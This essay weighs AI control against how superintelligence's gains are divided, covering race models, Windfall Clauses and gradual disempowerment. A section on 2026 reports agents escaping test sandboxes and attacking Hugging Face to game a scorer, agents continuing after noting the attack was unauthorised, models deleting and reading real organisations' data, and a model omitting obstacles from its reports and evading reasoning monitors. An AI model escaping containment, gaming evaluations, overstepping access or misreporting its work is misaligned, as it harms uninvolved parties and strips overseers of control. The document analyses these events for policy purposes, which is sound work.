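Comparing superintelligence to surgery works well for people who would get the treatment. If only the rich could afford the treatment, everyone else would face the dangers of the operation without the cure. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes it better to develop superintelligence sooner, presumably because they have the least to lose, but this also depends on the benefits reaching them. He also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if superintelligence caused human extinction.

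### Thompson's superintelligence that leaves people something

The comparison so far has equated loss of control with extinction, which Thompson thinks is too pessimistic. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants something they own, such as zinc. He asks when it would gain more by trading with them, or by taking only part of what they have, than by taking everything.

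If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the system trades, because buying zinc costs it less than being punished for stealing it. If the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, it has a reason to take only a little at a time, because people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less.

Even if people have nowhere to go, a single dominant system still has a reason to leave them something. Suppose it could seize everything in the first year, worth 100, but discouraged people would then produce only 20 a year for it to take. Or it could tax them 60 every year. Over ten years, seizing everything brings 280, while taxing brings 600. The tax is better for the system as long as it values what it takes next year at least half as much as what it takes this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and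 doesn't grow old.

Thompson's bleakest case is a system that will deal with people only once. People could then produce just enough for themselves, leaving the system almost nothing to steal. If it wanted more, it would have to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the system is impatient and people can neither punish it nor escape.

These conditions can fail together. A single system far stronger than anything else would remove both punishment and escape, leaving only patience to protect people. Growiec and Prettner think one system could well come to dominate, because software can copy itself onto any available computer and small differences in ability would grow as it improved itself.

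A system's patience protects people only if they produce something it can't get with fewer resources another way. In the example, suppose the system could clear people off their land and build robots that produced 500 a year. It would get 100 immediately and 500 every year afterwards, far more than the 60 from taxing people. A patient system would have even more reason to clear the land than an impatient one. This is the situation under full automation.

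Thompson replies that a superintelligence might leave zinc to people because its computing power had better uses, such as interstellar engineering. This argument from comparative advantage has the same weakness as it does in the debate about wages, since people's work might not be worth the land, food and energy they used. Thompson also suggests that people could pay an indifferent system to pollute less, but a system that needs nothing from people would have no reason to accept their money.

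Even if Thompson is right, a superintelligence that takes most of what people produce has no reason to honour their shares or pay the taxes they impose, and he accepts that it might keep them as well-fed slaves. His argument does make losing control less bad relative to dividing the gains badly. If a superintelligence that escaped control left everyone at their present standard of living, getting half a share would be as bad as losing 8 percentage points of the chance of control, instead of 6, and getting a hundredth would be as bad as losing 53, instead of 40.

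### A few owners with obedient machines

People who put control first often speak of "human control" as if all humans would share it. If a superintelligence obeyed one company's founders perfectly, humans would still have control in the usual sense. But most people would have no more say over the system than if it obeyed nobody, and they would depend on the founders' generosity.

The owners could be that generous with just 1% of total output, which would give everyone a hundredth of an equal share. People who would otherwise be at bare subsistence would then consume 100 times as much, ten times what they do now. On the logarithmic scale, this would bring them half the value of an equal share. Zvi expects most groups in sole control of a superintelligence to redistribute something, though not enough to reduce inequality much, and to keep power for themselves.

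He considers inequality a minor problem compared with losing control, but he still calls it suicidal to trust markets alone to divide the gains once people can't earn wages.

A strong reason to deal early with how the gains are divided is that a bad division may be hard to undo. Suppose a person gets a hundredth of an equal share for ten years, until a new government introduces a fair tax, and then a full share for the next ninety. Averaged over the century, the loss is equivalent to a drop of 4 percentage points in the chance of keeping control. If the government never changes, the loss is equivalent to a drop of 40 points. Most people have treated extinction as permanent and inequality as something voters can correct later. That is reasonable while governments need citizens to work, fight and pay taxes, but people who lost all these roles might gradually lose their influence too.

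The control-first argument depends more on whether the division could be corrected later, which is uncertain, than on the exact size of anyone's first dividend. If a company gives away 5% of its stock when it should have given 10%, a later parliament can repair the mistake. But a treaty that forbids heavy taxes on AI companies forever, or a system that obeys only its founders and their heirs, could be almost as hard to reverse as a loss of control.

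### Whether working on one problem takes effort from the other

Even if control matters more, it doesn't follow that people should stop working on how to divide the profits. Tax economists might not be much use in a laboratory that studies AI systems' goals. But money and political attention are easier to move between the two problems, so the problems could compete for them.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much money it might be worth spending to keep AI under control. He draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a risk of death of around 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

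In his main example, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade, even if Americans care only about themselves and not about future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

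Each extra dollar spent on safety reduces the risk less than the one before. In Jones's main example, spending the first 1% of GDP lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.033 percentage points. Once the country is spending 16%, another 1% lowers it by only 0.011 points. At some point, the money would do more good as income for people who had lost their wages, even if extinction would be far worse than lost wages.

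The country could easily afford both safety spending and payments to citizens if the amounts were small. Jones puts American GDP at about $85,000 per person, so 1% of it is $850 a year, close to the $819 that Sanders's fund could pay each American at a 4% payout. Spending the full 15.8% on safety would cost about $13,400 per person, which would compete for money with any serious plan to replace wages. Jones suggests that a tax on the specialised chips that AI systems run on could fund safety research. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid such a tax at first because it makes production more expensive, but it may be worth the added expense if AI development puts everyone's life at risk.

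## Evidence from 2026 on whether developers can control their systems

The control-first argument holds only if the chance of losing control is substantial. To see how large it must be, suppose someone could choose between an equal share of the gains with some risk of extinction and a smaller share with no risk. The table shows the risk above which the smaller share is the better choice, using the earlier example in which an equal share is 10,000 times subsistence.

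| Smaller share, as part of an equal one | Risk needed on the logarithmic scale | Risk needed on the scale that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Half | 7.5% | Under 0.1% |
| A tenth | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 1% |
| A thousandth | 75% | 10% |

The incidents of 2026 are only indirect evidence about this risk, because they involved systems well short of superintelligence. They provide some evidence of how well developers can contain, watch and stop their current systems.

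### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, many contacted each other, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

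Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. By 19 July, they had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

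Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check that the agents were trying to get around.

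The agents' goal was a test score, so the attack is weak evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake, but much better evidence that they can ignore limits they recognise. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, then carried on. Of the 533 agents in contact with each other while the attack was spreading, over 90% quickly joined it.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. They made repairs and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI,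 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that by then a week had passed since the break-in.

OpenAI had an interest in how people understood the attack, although much of what it admitted was embarrassing. The outside investigators were more independent. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and received over a thousand unedited transcripts. But they spent only six days there, mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their findings, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

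### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). It later disclosed a fourth case. According to the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*, one model downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records, and another uploaded harmful software that real systems installed. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth read someone's personal information.

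Anthropic had connected these tests to the internet by mistake. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* reports that in some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company under that impression hasn't clearly ignored its instructions. Such cases are better evidence of careless testing than of disobedient models, but a developer trying to keep control of a superintelligence would have to avoid both.

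A case from October looks more like the attack on Hugging Face. The research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a post on the Russian blog AndreyEx based on reporting by BleepingComputer.

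Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. The think tank's count could have risen because more people were looking for incidents after July, or because more were using agents.

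### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

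In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Pauses and delays cost a company money, so OpenAI's are better evidence than its statements that it takes the problem seriously, though they were short. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical", the highest level on its scale, for its ability to attack computer systems. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to improve AI.

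The new model was not clearly more obedient than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI decided after the July attack to spend much more on this kind of monitoring. thezvi expects the monitoring to lose its value soon in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that, for now, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch an escape attempt.

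### Reasons for confidence

None of the known incidents led to a lasting loss of control. OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face and locked away the model that had led the attack. It has since cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. A new system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's safety policy from November.

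During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

That claim comes from OpenAI itself. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

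A manager at the security company Forescout, writing for TechRadar, says it helped that the July attack happened during a test, because developers could fix the weaknesses before criminals used similar methods widely. This is a fair point, since tests are meant to find dangerous behaviour, although his company benefits when other firms worry about such attacks. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and it announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

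Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a strong interest in a low rating. The rating also covers only one current system, and a developer could assess that system correctly and still have no way to control a superintelligence.

Some fears have gone well beyond the evidence. The homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might have caused November's computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Investigators and the companies found ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

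More independent evidence may come soon. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

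A court case could also bring out more evidence. On the same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for endangering the public. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta is an elected official trying to win a case, and no court has tested his allegations. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

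### Estimates of an extremely bad outcome

No number of contained incidents can establish how likely a permanent loss of control is, so any estimate has to rely on judgement. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the average was 9%.

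The researchers answered long before the incidents of 2026, and expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects over decades. The question also covered any extremely bad outcome, whether or not it came from a loss of control.

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a higher figure in 2026. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the industry was not clearly on track to control superintelligence. He knows the technical problems well, and his statement does little to promote his employer's product. But he is one person, and people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried than most.

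On the logarithmic scale, a 5% risk would justify giving up a tenth of an equal share to be safe, but not half. A risk slightly above 10% would justify giving up half, but not nine tenths. So on this scale, neither estimate is high enough to make control matter more than preventing a division that leaves most people with almost nothing. On the scale that levels off, even a 5% risk would justify giving up 99% of an equal share.

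### Whether control pushed sharing aside in politics

In June and July 2026, Donald Trump and Altman both discussed public stakes in AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and over the next two months politicians and company leaders talked much more about control.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called for slower development, stronger safeguards and more cooperation. Amodei has access to information about advanced models that outsiders lack. His company could also benefit if its rivals slowed down, although it would have to slow down too.

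Later that month, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, and for a legal ban on models that fail. The American response was the voluntary White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Its supporters described it as morally binding. The accord encourages each company to monitor its models during training, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee to oversee the internal team. All four steps concern control, and none would give the public a share of the profits.

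Fear of losing control may have pushed aside efforts to share the gains. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The equity talks had produced no agreement before the attack became public, and they already faced legal and practical obstacles, so they might have stalled even without any incidents. No participant appears to have said that the attack changed the government's priorities, which would be better evidence.

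Sharing was also back in the news less than three weeks after the accord, when Anthropic and Elon Musk made their share pledges. In November, Trump was still talking about a government stake in Nvidia. Anthropic may have timed its pledge around its coming IPO rather than in response to the incidents.

The National links the October pledges to a growing public backlash against AI. It cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The 64% probably includes both people worried about jobs and people worried about rogue agents, but the question doesn't separate them. In a Quinnipiac poll, about 73% of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, which may have more to do with electricity bills than with jobs or rogue agents. If companies offer shares and safety controls to calm the same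 public anger, interest in both may grow or fade together, rather than one drawing attention from the other.

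## Promising to share the gains so that developers race less

Developers who expect one winner to take almost everything have a strong reason to hurry, which can mean skipping safety work. If they agreed in advance to share the gains, they would lose less by coming second and could be more careful. Deciding how to divide the gains would then be one way to keep control of superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a separate, less important problem.

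### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

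The winner's level of safety then determines what happens to everyone. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

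In this model, lower enmity reduces the risk, and promising to share the gains is one way to lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Teams that know more about each other's capabilities can also face a more dangerous race. For two completely hostile teams whose capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows how capable either of them is, but a 42% risk if both know both capabilities. The risk rises because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Inspections meant to enforce a safety agreement could therefore add to the danger if they also reveal who is winning.

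### A case with two teams

Suppose a team's rival keeps its safety at 0.9. The team can also stay at 0.9 and have a 50% chance of winning, or cut its safety to 0.7 and have an 80% chance.

If the rival's safe win is worth nothing to the team, caution is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and cutting safety work is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The team cuts, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 10% to 26%. If the rival's safe win is worth 0.8, caution is worth 0.81 and cutting only 0.70, so the team stays careful. The two choices are worth the same when the rival's safe win is worth about 0.41.

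A team that cared only about money, and valued every dollar equally, would reach that point if the winner had to give the loser about 29% of the gains.

It matters a great deal whether the teams agree before either has cut safety. If the rival has already cut its safety to 0.7, a team that stays at 0.9 wins only 20% of the time, while a team that matches the cut wins 50%. Staying at 0.9 is then the better choice only if the rival's safe win is worth more than 0.81 to the team, which would require sharing about 45% of the gains.

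Sharing could also benefit whoever gives the money away. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to compare control with division, a full equal share with a 74% chance of avoiding disaster is worth the same as 19% of that share with a 90% chance. Someone with an equal share could therefore give up four fifths of it to prevent the cut in safety and be no worse off.

### Adding a Windfall Clause to the race

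*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to this model. The winner gives an agreed fraction of its gains to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than their own profits, and "donation enmity" measures how much less. At 0.4, a firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whether it or its rival gave the dollar. A larger agreed fraction therefore makes it matter less to each firm who wins.

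In one example, two firms have an enmity of 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 2, and full knowledge of each other once the race begins. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge half of any gains and their donation enmity is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster falls to 13%. Each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.67, even though the winner gives away half its gains.

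If both firms pledge everything, neither gains by winning and the risk of disaster disappears. Each firm then values the result at 1 minus its donation enmity, so both are better off with the clause if their donation enmity is below about 0.4. The table shows the results of the same formulas for more dangerous races.

| Race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Each firm's expected payoff | Highest donation enmity at which firms would pledge everything |
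|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, enmity 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two firms, enmity 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Five firms, enmity 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two firms, enmity 0.5, capabilities only between 0 and 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Firms join more readily when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose by giving up the prize. In the race with five firms, they would sign even if they disliked the charities somewhat more than a rival's victory.

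Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm can't refuse and enjoy a safer race while the others give their gains away. They also find that firms would rarely want to leave once they knew who was ahead. Only a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway would gain nothing from the clause. For example, if the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 and the donation enmity is 0.2, a pledge of 45% would let it choose full safety and still win, raising its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.91.

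These results are encouraging, but they depend on much larger donations than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. In the race with two firms and a donation enmity of 0.2, the 9.8% owed on a $5 trillion profit would lower the chance of disaster only from 23% to 21%. The 28.6% owed on a $40 trillion profit would lower it to 18%.

The firms also have to care about the good causes. An investor who places no value on donations has a donation enmity of 1, and the pledge would not improve safety if such investors ran the firm. Under this model, many AI developers would benefit from signing. If they haven't signed, perhaps they think the race is safer than it is in the model, care little about the causes, or don't trust each other to pay.

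### When there is enough for everyone

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that very large gains should make rivals less eager to fight over them. In his example, two sides start with equal wealth and one of them takes 90% of the new total. If total wealth has grown by 50%, the other side ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total has grown a thousandfold, the other side is 200 times as rich as before.

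A side gains little by taking 90% instead of half. On the logarithmic scale, if both sides now consume 10 times subsistence, half of the new total would be worth 9.2 to each side and 90% would be worth 9.8. If trying to take 90% might start a war that destroyed everything, the attempt would need a 94% chance of success to be better than accepting half. Drexler concludes that each side should aim for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

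The next table shows how much a rival's safe win is worth to a developer, compared with its own safe win, when the winner has promised the loser part of the total.

| Loser's part of the total | If every dollar counts equally | On the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 29% | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

On the logarithmic scale, a promise of just 1% raises the value above 0.41, so caution is the better choice as long as the rival has not already cut safety. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that most people would be more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. If so, the logarithmic scale overstates the appeal of winning.

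This argument is convincing for people deciding about their own lives. It applies less well to companies, because a large investment fund with money in hundreds of firms has good reason to value every dollar about equally. A company run for such investors would need a promise nearer to 29%. A founder who already has more money than he can spend might accept far less, unless he was competing for something other than money.

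### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI developers. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate the programming behind AI research, and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each devotes 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, they finish in 18 months, and there is a 75% chance of catastrophe.

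In the main example, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. If it had to give a quarter of its wealth to the other two, it would have twice as much as each of them. The developers would then spend only about 8% of their computing power on capability research and take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If all three got the same amount whoever won, the chance would fall to 12%. A binding limit on research, set to maximise the developers' joint payoff, would reduce it to 6%.

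The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The 75% starting risk is an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend 50%. When the starting risk is 25% instead, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk to about 10%.

Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to go slower would not last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. An enforceable promise to share profits has an advantage because it reduces the reward for going faster.

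*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about countries, which can prefer to deploy an AI system first even when the risk outweighs the benefit. Suppose an advanced system costs $1 trillion to deploy, has an 80% chance of being safe, and would otherwise cause a disaster that costs each of two countries $20 trillion. Deploying it is worth the risk to a country only if a safe system would bring in more than $6.25 trillion. But a country that expects its rival to deploy faces the same risk whether or not it deploys too, so it prefers to go first if a safe system would bring in more than $1.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this range but doesn't make either country more willing to wait.

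If the loser received 44% of the gains, neither country would want to deploy first until the system was worth $11.25 trillion, the point at which the two together could expect to benefit. If they split the gains equally, neither would ever deploy just to beat the other.

The bleak result holds only if one country's patience has no effect on the other. If both might wait while researchers improved safety, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can last if countries choose it before the race starts and fear a disaster more than they value being first.

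Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would be as large as before. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence against this, though they lasted only weeks.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends this kind of model to deals between pairs of developers. The developers in each pair would share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance without an outside referee. Two developers could reach such a deal more easily than a whole industry could, but a third could still overtake them while they were being careful.

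### Rivals who want power or security

Profit sharing works only on people who are racing for profit. In the two-team case, suppose that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and that part of the value of winning is power that the winner won't share. If power makes up more than about 42% of that value, even an equal split of the money won't stop a team from cutting safety.

Governments may well value power that highly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. An offer of dividends won't reassure a country that expects to be conquered if it loses the race. Drexler also assumes that countries can find ways to defend themselves without threatening others, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that the desire for power over other people remains a problem.

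Developers who race because they think they are safer than their rivals can be just as hard to dissuade with a share of the profits. Suppose a country in Tan's example thinks that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then lowers the risk of a $20 trillion disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth $2 trillion to it even if the two split the profits equally. Greater fear of a disaster would make it want to win more. Tan sees this motive in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each presented their own company as a safer or better alternative to rivals.

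Rivals who want influence may need a share of the control as well as the money. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing AI systems that several companies or governments can direct together, so that each has less need to build its own first. This would give each partner some of the influence it wants, but the partners would have to agree on what the system should do.

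Promising a share of the gains may work better on countries that have no chance of winning the race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses using AI resources and technology to attract such countries to a safety treaty. Members would also restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't meet the treaty's standards. These measures could make it harder for a reckless developer to move abroad, though they would not directly slow the leaders.

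### Whether rivals would believe the promise

A promise affects the race only if the developers who might lose expect the winner to keep it. Suppose a promise, if kept, would make a rival's safe win worth 0.8 to a team, but the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will break it and leave the team with nothing. The rival's safe win is then worth only 0.4 to the team, and the team cuts safety after all.

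Companies could make the promise more believable by exchanging shares in advance. If two equal rivals each gave the other 29% of their stock, neither would have to rely on the winner's generosity. Competition authorities might object, since companies that own large parts of each other also have less reason to compete on price. The shares would still be worth little if the winner or its government could ignore the courts.

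### More competitors and more money for speed

Paying the losers can also bring more firms into the race. Suppose an agreement between two firms lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.28, as in the earlier example, but the promised payment attracted three more competitors. By the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster would be 29%, up from 23% with two firms and no agreement. A fund that paid the public instead of the losing firms would avoid this problem.

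But everyone who receives a share has some reason to want the profits soon, even if they don't mind which company wins. If AI companies were going to earn $10 trillion a year, a month's delay would cost the owners of a 1% share about $8 billion. Governments and pension funds that expected such payments might invest more in AI to get them sooner.

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would give managers more reason to race, because they would effectively control money that would otherwise go to shareholders. This objection is serious if managers can choose the charities, but much weaker if an independent distributor spends the money, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

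### When nobody knows how to make the AI safe

All these models assume that developers can get more safety by going slower. In the two-team case, a 10% risk of disaster remains even when both teams are careful, however they divide the profits. If the best available methods gave only a 50% chance of safety, even perfectly friendly teams using them would face a 50% risk.

The value of slowing down depends on how quickly researchers learn. In Tan's model, if each year of safety research removes about 18% of the remaining risk, five years gives a 63% chance that the system is safe. If each year removes only 2%, five years gives less than 10%. In Gan's main example, if developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even developers who cooperated perfectly would have no reason to slow down.

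## Whether people without wages could keep their share

Even if developers make superintelligence safe, and every system does what its owner tells it to, most people would still have no wages and would rely on whoever owned or taxed the machines to keep paying them. Some writers expect those payments to stop eventually, because people whom nobody needs lose the power to demand them. On this view, how a society divides the gains also affects who controls the machines, so postponing the division would be dangerous.

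### Why governments and companies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People influence them deliberately when they vote, protest or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that left its people hungry and illiterate would soon have less revenue and a weaker army.

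AI weakens the second kind of influence by replacing workers, and the first kind then weakens too. People without money can't affect what companies sell, and people without jobs can't exert pressure by striking. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and governments already gain from some things that are bad for people, such as an app that keeps teenagers awake at night. AI systems could pursue these gains more effectively than human employees, some of whom might have objected.

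People who lose influence in one area then lose it in others. A company that has replaced its workers can spend its larger profits on lobbying, and the resulting laws can make it richer still. The argument ends with people having too few resources to influence anything, and perhaps too few to feed themselves.

A government currently needs people in three ways, and full automation would remove them all:

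- **Taxes.** With few wages left to tax, the government would have to live mainly on taxes from companies and machines.
- **Security.** Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Obedient robots would fire.
- **Law.** AI systems could write and apply laws so complicated that no voter or member of parliament could follow them.

People might still hold elections, but they would understand less of what they were voting on and could not make the government respect the result.

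David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, made the argument more briefly to Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once AI can do everything more cheaply, in his view, citizens become an expense, and all they can do is campaign for a larger share.

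Culture may change for a similar reason. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes responding to the paper, accepts that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A society whose beliefs stopped people from working grew poor. If machines did the work, such beliefs could spread without shrinking the economy.

All of this could happen while AI systems did exactly what their users wanted, such as raising a company's profits or a ministry's revenue. Owners who kept human staff out of kindness would have to charge more than their rivals and might lose their customers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system obedient would not be enough. Obedient systems could also help citizens, for example by warning them about a harmful law, but a warning doesn't give people anything to bargain with.

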